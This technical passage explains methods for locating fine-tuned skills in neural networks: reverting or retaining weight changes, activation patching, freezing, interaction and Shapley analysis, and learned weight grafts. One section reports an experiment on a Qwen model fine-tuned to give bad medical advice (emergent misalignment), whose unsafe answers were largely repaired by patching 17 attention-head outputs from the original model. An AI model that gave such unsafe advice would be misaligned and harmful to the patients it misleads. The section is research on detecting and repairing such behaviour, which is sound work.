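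Re-initialisation is a reversion in which the base model is an untrained network. Like ablation, it removes everything a layer has learned, but it restores the weights the layer had when its neighbours started learning. Studying a later stage of training requires a trained network as the base model.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) applied the reset test in this way in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on medical images such as retinal photographs and chest X-rays, then returned one layer at a time to its ImageNet weights. The networks depended on the changes in only a few layers. In ResNet50, these were the final layers, which produce the classification, and layers where the image scale changes.

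Matsoukas and colleagues interpret a harmless reset as evidence that the fine-tuned network still uses the layer's ImageNet features, which does not mean the layer is unimportant. They also fine-tuned DeiT, an image transformer, from random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. Its average recall on a set of skin-lesion images was 0.607, compared with 0.824 when fine-tuning began from the pretrained weights. Most of this benefit depended on having pretrained weights in the early layers. Yet when DeiT had started from pretrained weights throughout, resetting individual layers to those weights after fine-tuning did little damage. The network therefore depended much more on the pretrained weights in its early layers than on fine-tuning's changes to any one of those layers.

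### Copying an output and copying the weights that compute it

Activation patching normally uses one model and two prompts. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves a component's output. During a second run, on the test prompt, the researcher replaces that component's output with the saved one, and the remaining layers compute from it. The score shows whether the difference between the component's two outputs matters for the answer.

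Dahiya and Blondin patched activations at the second mention of the repeated name. Their source prompt had "Alice" there instead of "John", and they copied the residual stream at that word, in layers 3 to 5, into the run on the original sentence. At step 2,000 this raised the 160-million-weight model's score from −0.753 to +0.200. The copied vectors contained everything the model had computed about that word by those layers, so the result shows where useful or harmful information is present but doesn't identify the component that produced it.

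In a second test, random vectors of the same length raised the score to +0.167, almost as much as the vectors from the "Alice" sentence. Most of the effect therefore came from erasing the old state rather than from the new content, so the patch worked in practice like an ablation. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether a vector's content mattered elsewhere by changing only the value vectors that the harmful heads read at the first mention of the name. The heads then promoted the name those vectors carried, which is evidence that they copy names.

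After a weight swap, the component still computes its own output, using its new weights to process the input it receives from the rest of the hybrid model. Dahiya and Blondin compared swapping weights with copying an output by doing both on the same attention head.

They first chose the head by mean-ablating every head at the end of training and finding the one whose ablation lowered the score most. In the 160-million-weight model, ablating this head reduced the score from 3.790 to 1.131, though the model still rated the correct name as more likely on 77.7% of prompts. At the final word, the head directs 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, that share was below 1%. Because the early head did almost nothing for this task, returning it to its step-2,000 weights would probably have much the same effect as ablating it. In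 a post-trained model, the two interventions could have very different effects, because heads are usually already useful before post-training begins.

For the *activation graft*, they ran the final checkpoint on each test prompt, saved the head's output and inserted it into the early checkpoint's run on the same prompt. For the *parameter transplant*, they copied the head's query, key, value and output weights, along with its own biases, into the early checkpoint and ran that model normally. They did not copy the attention layer's output bias because all the heads share it. The transplant is a retention experiment in which the early checkpoint serves as the base model, although both checkpoints come from pretraining.

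| Number of weights | Score at early checkpoint | Score at final checkpoint | Change from graft | Change from transplant | Recovery from transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +3.790 | +0.583 | +1.602 | 0.353 |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +3.093 | +0.752 | +2.578 | 0.679 |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +3.226 | Not reported | +1.527 | 0.405 |

The transplant made the average score positive in all three models and raised accuracy to 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0% respectively. In the two models with both results, its effect was roughly three times as large as the graft's, even though the graft includes the work of the final checkpoint's earlier layers. The final checkpoint produced the grafted output for a different residual stream and different later layers, whereas the transplanted head could respond to the signals present in the early checkpoint. The experiment does not establish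 that this caused the difference in effect, but it does show that a graft's effect is not an upper limit on a transplant's.

Dahiya and Blondin also used different controls for the two operations and advise against pooling the results. For the graft, they inserted the output of another head with a similar output size, which changed the score by +0.013 in the smallest model and −0.351 in the 410-million-weight model. For the transplant, they copied eight randomly chosen heads at once. Recovery was −0.047, 0.107 and 0.059 across the three model sizes, far below that of the single chosen head. This control copied more weights but excluded the twenty heads that most directly raised the correct name's logit. It therefore shows that copying late weights does not generally help, but not that the chosen head is better than the strongest alternatives.

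A third check tested whether the early head's output was already correct but too weak. Multiplying that output by 16 moved the smallest model's score only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the model still ranked the wrong name above the right one. The transplant had a larger effect, so it must change what the head computes as well as the size of its output.

### Patching between a fine-tuned model and its base

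In activation patching, the researcher can also run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copy a component's output from one to the other. This is easy to mistake for a weight swap because the replacement comes from the base model in both cases.

The difference is clearest for a single matrix. Let $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{ft}}$ be its inputs in the two models. Its outputs differ by

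$$W_{\text{ft}}\,x_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}\,x_{\text{base}} = \Delta x_{\text{ft}} + W_{\text{base}}\,(x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

The term $\Delta x_{\text{ft}}$ comes from changes to the matrix itself. The rest of the difference comes from changes to the matrix's input, which occur because fine-tuning also changed weights elsewhere in the model. Reverting the matrix removes only $\Delta x_{\text{ft}}$, whereas patching in the base model's output removes the whole difference. An attention head has several matrices and a nonlinear step, but its output also depends on both its own weights and its input.

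An exploratory experiment from 2026 illustrates the problem. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran this model alongside the original and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 with the original's outputs for the same heads. An AI judge then rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which model had written them.

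| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 head outputs patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The experiment copied the outputs of 17 heads from the original model rather than any weights, so the original model must run beside the patched one for each piece of text. The experimenter did not build a version with the repair stored in its weights. The result shows that restoring these outputs is nearly enough to restore safe answers, but not that fine-tuning changed the 17 heads.

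According to the experimenter, fine-tuning had not changed the 17 heads. The training used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small learned correction to selected matrices. The experimenter describes a rank-1 adapter on the MLP down matrices, meaning that each correction is the product of one column of numbers and one row. If that is right, the heads have identical weights in the two models, so their delta is zero. Their outputs differ only because altered MLPs in earlier layers have changed their inputs. Swapping the heads' weights would then leave the fine-tuned model unchanged, with 3 safe answers instead of 27.

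The description of the adapter may be worth checking. The search ranked 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons by how much the adapter had changed them, then tested the top 200. If the adapter had altered the down matrices in all 28 layers, MLP slices would have taken all 200 places and no head would have been tested. But the final selection contained only heads, so the adapter may have covered fewer layers, or it may have altered attention matrices too. The models came from a public Hugging Face collection, *Model Organisms for EM* (EM is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly more broadly). For a related 14-billion-weight model, the collection includes adapters of both rank 1 and rank 32, so it can't be used to determine which matrices changed in the 7-billion-weight version.

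Comparing the two checkpoints tensor by tensor would show whether the heads' weights changed. If they did, reverting them might recover some safe answers, but the heads would still receive altered inputs from the fine-tuned layers below. If only MLP weights changed, the informative swap would be to revert the down matrices in earlier layers. The patching result would still be useful, because it shows that the MLP changes affect the medical answers largely through these heads.

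The experimenter offers the numbers as worked examples, since they come from one training seed, small sets of questions and an AI judge instead of clinicians. On a multiple-choice medical test, patching the 17 chosen heads raised the model's preference for safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 randomly chosen units. The patch also affected answers outside medicine. It raised the model's preference for correct answers on an unrelated science test by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, though science accuracy stayed at 100%. Putting three safe example answers in the prompt, with no patching, produced 23 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones.

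The method also worked on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The first attempt nearly failed, and the improvement came only after the experimenter loosened the search's limit on changes in the science score. Both fine-tuned models used adapters on frozen weights. The experimenter doubts that the method would work on models fine-tuned by updating all their weights, because their internal coordinates might no longer match those of the original.

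### Freezing a part during training

Freezing means keeping some weights fixed while the others train. A researcher might freeze a model's attention weights at their base values and fine-tune only its MLPs. Reverting the attention weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model also produces a network with base attention weights and fine-tuned MLPs, but the MLP weights are different because they were trained alongside changing attention weights instead of the fixed base ones.

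Reverting weights after training and freezing them during training can therefore give opposite answers without contradicting each other. Suppose attention and MLP weights can each learn a skill, but ordinary training puts most of it in attention. Reverting attention would remove much of the skill, while freezing attention would force the MLPs to learn it and might leave the final score unchanged. Reversion tests where the skill is in the trained model, while freezing tests whether training could have produced a different model with the same skill. Similarly, an experiment that trains only the attention output matrices can show that changing those matrices is enough to improve reasoning, but not that they carry the improvement when all the weights are trained.

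Zhang and colleagues directly compared freezing, removing and resetting residual blocks in ResNets. They froze all but the first block in each stage at their random starting weights and trained the rest. They also trained networks with the same blocks removed. The table gives the error rates for both, along with the average result of resetting just one of those blocks after normal training.

| Dataset and network | Normal training | One block reset afterwards | All selected blocks frozen | All selected blocks removed |
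|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 152 layers | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

In the 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, freezing the selected blocks raised the error by less than one percentage point. Resetting all of them together after normal training raised it much more. The blocks had the same random weights in both cases, but the rest of the network could adapt to them only in the frozen run. A researcher who saw only the frozen result might have concluded that the blocks contributed almost nothing to the normally trained network.

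On ImageNet, the 152-layer network did better with frozen random blocks than with those blocks removed, so it had apparently learned to use their outputs. The 50-layer network did better with the blocks removed. Telling whether a part that never trains helps or hinders the rest therefore requires comparing freezing with removal.

Freezing avoids one difficulty of weight swaps because the trainable weights can adapt to the fixed ones during training. However, it requires a new training run for every mask, whereas swaps can test many masks on the same pair of checkpoints. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so detecting small differences between frozen and unfrozen models requires several seeds.

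### Which question each method answers

In the table, $C$ is the part under study and the base model is the one from before the training stage of interest.

| Method | What the researcher puts in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or random ablation | A zero, an average or an unrelated output | Does the finished model use $C$ for this task, whenever it learned to do so? |
| Re-initialisation | The random weights from which $C$ started | Does the trained network need anything that $C$ learned during the whole of training? |
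| Reversion | $C$'s base weights in the fine-tuned model | Does the fine-tuned model need the changes that the later training made to $C$? |
| Retention | $C$'s fine-tuned weights in the base model | Do the changes to $C$ improve the base model on their own? |
| Activation patching between prompts | $C$'s output on another prompt | Does the difference between $C$'s outputs on the two prompts affect the answer? |
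| Activation patching between models | $C$'s output from the other model on the same prompt | Does the difference in $C$'s output affect the answer, whether it began in $C$ or in earlier layers? |
| Freezing | $C$'s base weights throughout a new training run | Can training produce the behaviour without changing $C$? |

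## Why can undoing a change cost nothing when that change alone restores the skill?

Reversion and retention can give opposite results for the same weights. For example, Liao and colleagues trained a CLIP model to recognise patterns in financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the attention value and output matrices left accuracy at 98.5%, but keeping only the changes to those matrices gave 82.2%, a recovery of 0.808.

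### The five CLIP experiments

CLIP turns an image into a vector and chooses the class whose text description has the most similar vector. Liao and colleagues held the text vectors fixed and trained only the last six blocks of the image network. They used a program to draw the charts, which show 13 patterns such as the "double top", with 400 training and 60 test images of each. They then trained CLIP in the same way on flower photographs, satellite images and aircraft photographs, and repeated the flower experiment on a smaller version of CLIP. In the table, "VO" stands for the value and output matrices, and drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

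| Test | Base accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Recovery, VO only | Recovery, MLP only | Cost of reverting VO | Cost of reverting MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 0.547 | 0.862 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% | 97.7% | 0.869 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 0.428 | 0.682 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.7% | 97.4% | 0.438 | 0.808 | 3.0 | 12.4 |

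The MLP changes recovered more than the value and output changes in every setting. The query and key changes recovered the least, between 0.132 and 0.354. Reverting any one of the three groups lowered performance by at most five points in twelve of the fifteen cases. Two of the three exceptions were on aircraft, where the model had to tell apart 100 types and still made many mistakes after training.

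Liao and colleagues predicted that reverting the value and output changes would lower the score by at most five points, and that keeping only those changes would recover at most 0.25 of the gain, while the MLP changes would recover at least half. The prediction failed because all five value-output recoveries exceeded 0.25. The experiments show that a change can recover much of the gain on its own even when reverting it lowers the score only slightly.

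The prediction comes from an internal protocol without an independent timestamp, and Liao and colleagues designed some later analyses after seeing the accuracy results. All five models share one training recipe, so the effects may differ in size in language models.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Reversion tests whether a part's changes are necessary when all the other changes are in place, and retention tests whether they are sufficient when none of the others are. A part can pass either test and fail the other.

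In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same asymmetry for activations. Copying an activation from a run on a normal prompt into a run on an altered one can show that the activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction can show that it is necessary. They illustrate the difference with logic gates, and the same illustration works for weight changes. Suppose a delta has two parts, A and B, and the score is 1 when the model has the skill and 0 otherwise.

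| | Either part suffices (OR) | Both parts are needed (AND) | Each part adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Score with B only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cost of reverting A** | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **Recovery from A alone** | 1 | 0 | ½ |

When either of two fine-tuned parts, A or B, is enough to produce the skill, reverting just one leaves the skill intact because the other still supplies it. A researcher who only reverts parts one at a time would therefore find no source for the skill, but one who retains each part alone and reverts the rest would find both. When the skill needs both parts, a researcher would find both by reverting one at a time and neither by retaining one at a time.

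*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this for activation patching and works out which sets of connections are sufficient or necessary. Applied to weight swaps, its result means that restoring a skill requires copying every part of each AND combination but only one part of each OR combination. Removing the skill requires reverting every part of each OR combination but only one part of each AND combination. The weights a researcher must copy to restore a skill can therefore differ from those they must revert to remove it.

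Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes, because it usually counts something as a cause only if removing it changes the outcome. The value and output changes in the chart model fail that test even though they can produce most of the skill.

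### Measuring the interaction

Real scores rarely fit a logic gate exactly. The *interaction* between two parts measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = S(\text{both}) - S(A \text{ only}) - S(B \text{ only}) + S(\text{base})$$

The interaction is −1 when either part suffices, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when each adds half. In the earlier two-by-two example, with scores of 40, 60, 70 and 80, it is 80 − 60 − 70 + 40 = −10. As *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) explains for model inputs, a negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one means that the parts together provide something they do not provide separately.

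The interaction is also the exact difference between what reversion and retention measure. If B is everything in the delta outside A, rearranging the formula gives

$$I(A,B) = \underbrace{\big[S(\text{both}) - S(B \text{ only})\big]}_{\text{cost of reverting } A} - \underbrace{\big[S(A \text{ only}) - S(\text{base})\big]}_{\text{gain from retaining } A}$$

For attention in the two-by-two example, this is 10 − 20 = −10. For the value and output changes in the chart model, it is 0 − 68.6, or −68.6 percentage points. On aircraft it is about 6.1 − 18.5, or −12.4 points, so there is also redundancy there, but much less. These two figures are slightly approximate because Liao and colleagues treat one bias differently in reversion than in retention.

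A negative interaction means that a part matters more once the other is gone, and the effect can be large. In the chart, reverting only the MLP changes leaves accuracy at 97.1%. Reverting the value and output changes as well leaves essentially only the query and key changes, and accuracy falls to about 42%. So reverting the value and output changes lowers accuracy by about 55 points when the MLP changes are also reverted, but not at all when the MLP changes are in place.

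Liao and colleagues saw a similar difference with a finer edit. They matched directions in the attention weights to text descriptions and removed the directions that matched financial terms. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in the complete fine-tuned chart model. In the model that kept only the value and output changes, it lowered recovery by about 0.37, or roughly 31 points. The comparison is approximate because the removal procedures differed somewhat between the two models, and both also removed some pretrained weight along those directions.

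### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In the chart model, keeping only the value-output, query-key or MLP change recovers 0.808, 0.337 or 0.989 of the gain, respectively. These recoveries add up to 213%. The losses from reverting each change on its own add up to 2.6 points, or about 3% of the gain. As in the two-by-two example, neither set of figures divides the improvement into shares. Because the changes are redundant, the recoveries sum to more than 100% of the gain and the losses to less. If the changes had depended on one another, the losses would have had the larger sum.

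Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. They estimate the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure, and these shares can add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes. If every case required both of two exposures, removing either one would prevent all the cases, so each would have a share of 100%.

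The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, gives each part a share of the gain, and these shares add up to the full gain. A part's Shapley value is the average rise in score when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added to the base model. With two parts there are only two orders, so the value is the average of the gain from retaining the part and the loss from reverting it. In the two-by-two example, attention gets (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points and the MLP gets (30 + 20)/2 = 25, which add up to the full gain of 40.

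The average hides the interaction. All three models below have the same base and fine-tuned scores and the same Shapley values.

| Attention changes only | MLP changes only | Interaction | Shapley value, attention | Shapley value, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | −10 | 15 | 25 |
| 55 | 65 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 40 | 50 | +30 | 15 | 25 |

In the last model, the attention changes have no effect on their own, but removing them lowers the score by 30 points. The Shapley values do not show this. They also give each part half the credit in all three columns of the logic-gate table. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that values for individual parts cannot show synergy or redundancy in general, and describes versions that also report interactions.

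Splitting the chart model's gain this way gives 34.3 points to the value and output changes and 50.6 to the rest of the delta. Saying that value and output changes "account for 40% of the improvement" would correctly report the Shapley value, but a reader might reasonably expect accuracy to fall without them, and it doesn't. The two hybrid scores are more informative than the average. The Shapley value becomes more useful when there are too many parts to list every hybrid, although calculating it exactly for *n* parts still requires all 2ⁿ scores.

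### How the score can create redundancy

The negative interaction in the chart model might mean that training stored two copies of the skill. It can also arise when the parts contribute separately but the score stops rising before all their contributions are added.

Suppose the attention changes always add 3 to an image's margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) and the MLP changes always add 5. The model is correct when the margin is above zero.

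| Changes present | Margin on an easy image | Correct? | Margin on a hard image | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | No | −6 | No |
| Attention only | +1 | Yes | −3 | No |
| MLP only | +3 | Yes | −1 | No |
| Both | +6 | Yes | +2 | Yes |

The two parts' contributions to the margin add up, so their interaction is zero on both images. But either part alone is enough for a correct answer on the easy image, while the hard image requires both. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in activation patching, a measure with a threshold can make a real contributor look unimportant, or make one contributor among many look decisive because it happened to move the model past the threshold.

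The CLIP results suggest that this explains much of the redundancy. The recoveries that Liao and colleagues report for the value-output, query-key and MLP changes add up to very different totals depending on the score used.

| Test | Sum of recoveries, accuracy | Sum of recoveries, loss | Sum of recoveries, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 2.13 | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| Flowers | 1.61 | 1.75 | 0.96 |
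| Satellite images | 2.18 | 2.27 | 0.93 |
| Aircraft | 1.30 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.96 |

Independent contributions would give a sum of 1. Measured by margin, all five sums are fairly close to 1, although positive and negative interactions may be cancelling out. Loss has no sharp threshold, but it flattens once the model is confident in the right answer, and its sums are as high as those for accuracy. Reverting the value and output changes also lowered the average margin in all five settings, by between 0.98 and 2.94. The same reversions had no clear effect on loss for charts and satellite images, but raised it by 0.20 for aircraft.

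The chart model still gives correct answers without the value and output changes, so those changes are redundant for that purpose. But this doesn't show that attention and the MLPs learned the same thing.

Comparing individual images leads to a similar conclusion. Liao and colleagues found that the two retained models corrected the same 532 (79%) of the 674 chart images that the base model had misclassified. Because each model corrected most of the images, the expected overlap would have been about 77% even if their corrections had been independent. On aircraft, the overlap was only 25% of the base model's errors, but well above the 14% expected from independence. Liao and colleagues point out that some images may be easier for any partly trained model, so they call the overlap *operational redundancy*, meaning that different weight changes recover the same behaviour, whether or not they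 do so by the same computation.

The high recoveries could depend on something specific to the value and output matrices, or any set of changes that large might have done as well. To test this, Liao and colleagues used *matched random subsets*. In each trained layer, they kept the changes to a random sixth of the attention and MLP weights, which is as many weights as the value and output matrices contain. They did this ten times per setting and compared the results with keeping only the changes to the value and output matrices.

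| Test | Loss recovery, value and output weights | Loss recovery, average random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.745 | 0.555 |
| Flowers | 0.629 | 0.344 |
| Satellite images | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 0.484 | 0.260 |

The value and output weights beat all ten random subsets in every setting, so the location of the changes matters. Yet a random sixth of the changes recovered more than half of the loss improvement on charts. Keeping a random sixth is roughly like applying the whole delta at a sixth of its strength, with some noise, so this result is further evidence that the score rises steeply at first and then levels off. Without the random subsets, a recovery of 0.745 would have looked like stronger evidence about the value and output matrices than it is. The comparison controls for the number of weights but not for how far they moved, so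 larger changes in the value and output matrices could explain part of their advantage.

### Self-repair by later layers

Reverting a part can also leave the skill mostly intact because later layers compensate for the part's altered output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion weights, using that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer than before. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

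Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single attention heads in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head's output was replaced. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original contribution.

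Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the effect, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation layer. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the lost head contributed 0.5 of it, and the scale rises by 2%. The other contributions grow from 9.5 to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. This probably matters less for a reversion, because the part still runs on its base weights. In the chart model, training had changed the combined value and output operation by only about 1% of its size.

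More specific backups can compensate for a loss almost completely. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Dahiya and Blondin used. Three heads normally supply the correct name. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

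Gong and colleagues prove that tests on the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part, since removing either one may change nothing. They instead measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The same comparison works for weight swaps, as with the rise from 0 to 55 points in the chart model. The comparison combines all the interactions between a part and the group already reverted, including those that involve three or more parts.

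Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a dormant backup. They propose that some later parts constantly oppose an earlier signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they gradually varied the signal in four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true or false. A dormant backup would not respond at first and then would respond abruptly, but 68 of the 81 later parts they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them by opposing it. They chose these parts for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for whole models.

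If a later part cancels a third of an earlier part's contribution in both the base and the fine-tuned model, it equally reduces the gain from keeping only the earlier part's change and the drop from undoing only that change. This cancellation produces no interaction, so it cannot explain the contrast in the chart model. Either a backup that becomes active only after a loss or a score that levels off can explain it.

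Self-repair also complicates the claim that other *changes* replaced the reverted ones, because the repair may come from later weights that fine-tuning never touched. Ahmad and colleagues found the same opposing response in the base versions of their models, so it did not begin with instruction tuning. A researcher can test for self-repair by reverting the part while holding the outputs of later parts at their values from the complete fine-tuned model. If the score then falls, the later parts had been compensating. Gong and colleagues did this with GPT-2's backup heads after removing the main heads, and performance dropped sharply. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can compensate in CLIP, but their experiments do not separate this compensation from the effect of the other weight changes.

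### Interpreting a null result

If reverting a part doesn't lower the score on a test, the rest of the fine-tuned model can do without that part's changes, on that test and by that score. This can help someone who wants to discard part of the delta and keep the accuracy, but it doesn't show that the changes contribute nothing. The measurement may also be too imprecise to detect a small loss. For the value and output changes on charts, the 95% interval for the drop in score runs from −0.8 to +0.8 points, so a loss of half a point remains possible.

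If retaining a part recovers none of the skill, its changes are not sufficient on their own in the base model. The skill may still depend on them in the fine-tuned model, as in the AND column of the logic-gate table, or the part may be incompatible with the base weights around it. A failed retention is therefore weak evidence that training in that part was irrelevant.

Null results in both directions are stronger evidence that a part doesn't matter. If the delta has only two parts, they mean that the part has no effect on the score, whether or not the other part's changes are present. With three parts, they can still mislead. Suppose a skill appears whenever at least two of the three parts have their fine-tuned values. Reverting one part doesn't lower the score, because the other two are enough. Retaining only one part doesn't raise the score above its base value, because one is not enough.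 Every part gives two null results, even though the three together produce the whole skill. Reverting two parts at once would reveal this, because the score would fall to its base value.

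## How few weights carry a fine-tuned skill, and are they the ones that moved most?

The smallest parts that Liao and colleagues swapped in CLIP held about a sixth of the trained attention and MLP weights. Panigrahi and colleagues searched for much smaller parts by letting an optimiser choose individual weights from the delta. They found that a hybrid with fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights could do nearly as well as the complete fine-tuned model.

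### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Let $L$ be the loss on a task and $s$ the largest number of weights the mask may select. The best mask is the solution of

$$\min_{m} \; L(\theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta) \quad \text{with every } m_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and at most } s \text{ ones}$$

Gradient descent cannot adjust entries that jump between 0 and 1, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries vary continuously. They give each weight an adjustable number $S_i$ and pass it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a starting mask $m^0$, the working mask is

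$$m = m^0 \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - m^0) \odot \sigma(S)$$

The starting mask selects the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning. At first every $\sigma(S_i)$ is close to 0, so the working mask is almost the same as the starting one. Raising $S_i$ removes weight $i$ if the starting mask included it, and adds it otherwise. The search stops after 100 steps, which keeps the mask close to the starting one. A usable mask contains only zeros and ones, so the intermediate values need rounding at the end.

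For a weight outside the starting mask, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_i} = \Delta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \, \sigma(S_i)\,(1 - \sigma(S_i))$$

The product of the first two factors is the delta times the gradient, which Sun and colleagues use in their shortcut. But this search recomputes the gradient in the current hybrid at every step, so it can account for the weights it has already added. The last factor is tiny when $\sigma(S_i)$ is near 0, which may be why the search needs a learning rate of ten million.

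For the main results, the starting mask contained the 0.001% of weights that moved most, and the final mask could contain up to 0.01%. The search could therefore have added up to nine-tenths of the weights in the final mask.

### Results on RoBERTa

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks. Some tasks involve a single sentence, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and others involve a pair, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They kept the embeddings and output head frozen. The table gives average scores, using accuracy for most tasks and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for two.

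| Tasks and training examples per class | Fine-tuned score | Grafted score | Fine-tuned calibration error | Grafted calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, 64 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| Single sentences, 4,096 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Sentence pairs, 64 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 25.3 | 17.5 |
| Sentence pairs, 4,096 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

With 4,096 examples per class, the graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task. With 64 examples per class, three tasks fell below 95%, the lowest to about 93%.

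These percentages overstate the graft's contribution because they include what the base model could already do. Calculating recovery requires the base model's score, which can be estimated from a control in the same paper that grafts randomly chosen weights. This control grafts so few weights that it should hardly change the base model. The table compares learned and random grafts of 0.01% of the weights. It also includes a graft chosen by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the pretrained model's predictions are to each weight.

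| Task | Random graft | Fisher graft | Learned graft | Fine-tuned model | Approximate recovery, learned graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 1.01 |
| AG News (topic) | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 0.94 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 0.91 |
| QQP (do the questions match?) | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 0.88 |

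A recovery of about 0.9 is still high for one weight in ten thousand. Making the random grafts a hundred times larger raised their scores by at most two points, whereas in CLIP a random sixth of the changes had recovered much of the gain. The Fisher grafts did worse than the learned ones because sensitivity alone doesn't measure whether fine-tuning changed a weight usefully. The Fisher and learned grafts shared only about a tenth of their weights.

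A few thousand weights, 0.01% of the total, were enough for most of the improvement, but the rest was much less concentrated. Averaged over these four tasks, the score was 86.1 with those weights, 87.2 with 1% of the weights, and 88.2 with the complete fine-tuned model.

Grafts needed to be larger with more training data, though not in proportion. With about ten times as many examples, the graft needed 0.03% of the weights to keep 95% of the fine-tuned score. GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as current language models do, needed 0.05%. Even with that graft, three of its twelve tasks kept only 93% to 95% of the fine-tuned score at the larger training size.

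### Better calibration and transfer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error in the first table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with fuller bins given more weight. The fine-tuned models were overconfident. On QNLI, grafting reduced the error from 10.2 to 1.0.

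Panigrahi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the graft isolates the core of the skill and leaves out quirks of the training data. A simpler explanation is that the graft contains less of the delta. In the CLIP satellite experiment, a hybrid with part of the delta gave mostly correct answers but by smaller margins, which means lower confidence. The calibration error also grew with the size of the graft, from 2.2 at 0.01% of the weights to 3.6 at 1% and 8.6 for the whole delta.

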